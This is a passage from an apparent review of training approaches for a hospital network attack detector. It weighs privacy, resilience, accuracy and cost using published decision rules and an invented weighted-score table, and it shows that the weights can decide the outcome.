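None of these reviews combines privacy, resilience, accuracy and cost in a single score. The closest is a set of decision rules from Diniz and colleagues, which has no numerical weights. They recommend distributed training in three situations:

- Law or institutional policy prevents data sharing.
- A site's own data are not enough to train an adequate model.
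- The model must work well at other sites, even at some cost in performance.

They recommend centralised training when privacy constraints are manageable and at least one of these conditions holds: small performance gains are critical, the patterns to detect are rare, or the infrastructure for distributed training is missing. They would reserve local-only training for models that will never leave their site.

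A hospital group that wants an attack detector could meet conditions on both lists. Attacks are rare, which favours centralised training, while policy may restrict the sharing of audit logs, which favours distributed training. The rules imply that a legal ban takes priority, but they don't cover how to weigh a restriction that the hospitals could satisfy with effort, for example by removing patient readings and replacing names with codes.

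Resilience is not among the conditions, and Diniz and colleagues mention only that the number of points of failure can count for or against an approach, depending on the use. Computing time plays a small part. They conclude that privacy techniques rarely double the time needed to develop a model, but warn that slower predictions could limit deployment. In one of the mortality studies reviewed by Tahir and colleagues, however, training took about nine times as long as in the centralised version, and prediction about 40 times as long. Such a delay in prediction would matter most for a detector that blocks traffic automatically.

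Fatima and colleagues use a numerical score to rate the quality of studies, not of systems. A study can earn one point each for discussing threats, the benefits of intrusion detection and the limits of medical devices, and up to two points for the rank of its journal. All 32 studies scored between 4 and 5 out of 5. No points depend on whether the researchers measured privacy or resilience.

Hospitals could build their own weighted score, but the weights might decide the outcome. In an invented example, they rate each approach from 0 to 10:

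| Criterion | Centralised | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 8 |
| Privacy | 4 | 7 |
| Resilience | 6 | 6 |
| Cost | 8 | 5 |
| Total, equal weights | 27 | 26 |
| Total, privacy counted twice | 31 | 33 |

Centralised training wins by one point with equal weights and loses by two if privacy counts double. The ratings would also differ in quality. The hospitals could base the accuracy rating on published comparisons, though mostly clinical ones, but would have to estimate privacy and resilience largely from their own system's design. A weighted sum also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a failure on another, but no gain in recall can make up for pooling a dataset illegally. Hospitals would therefore have to remove the unlawful options before adding up the scores.
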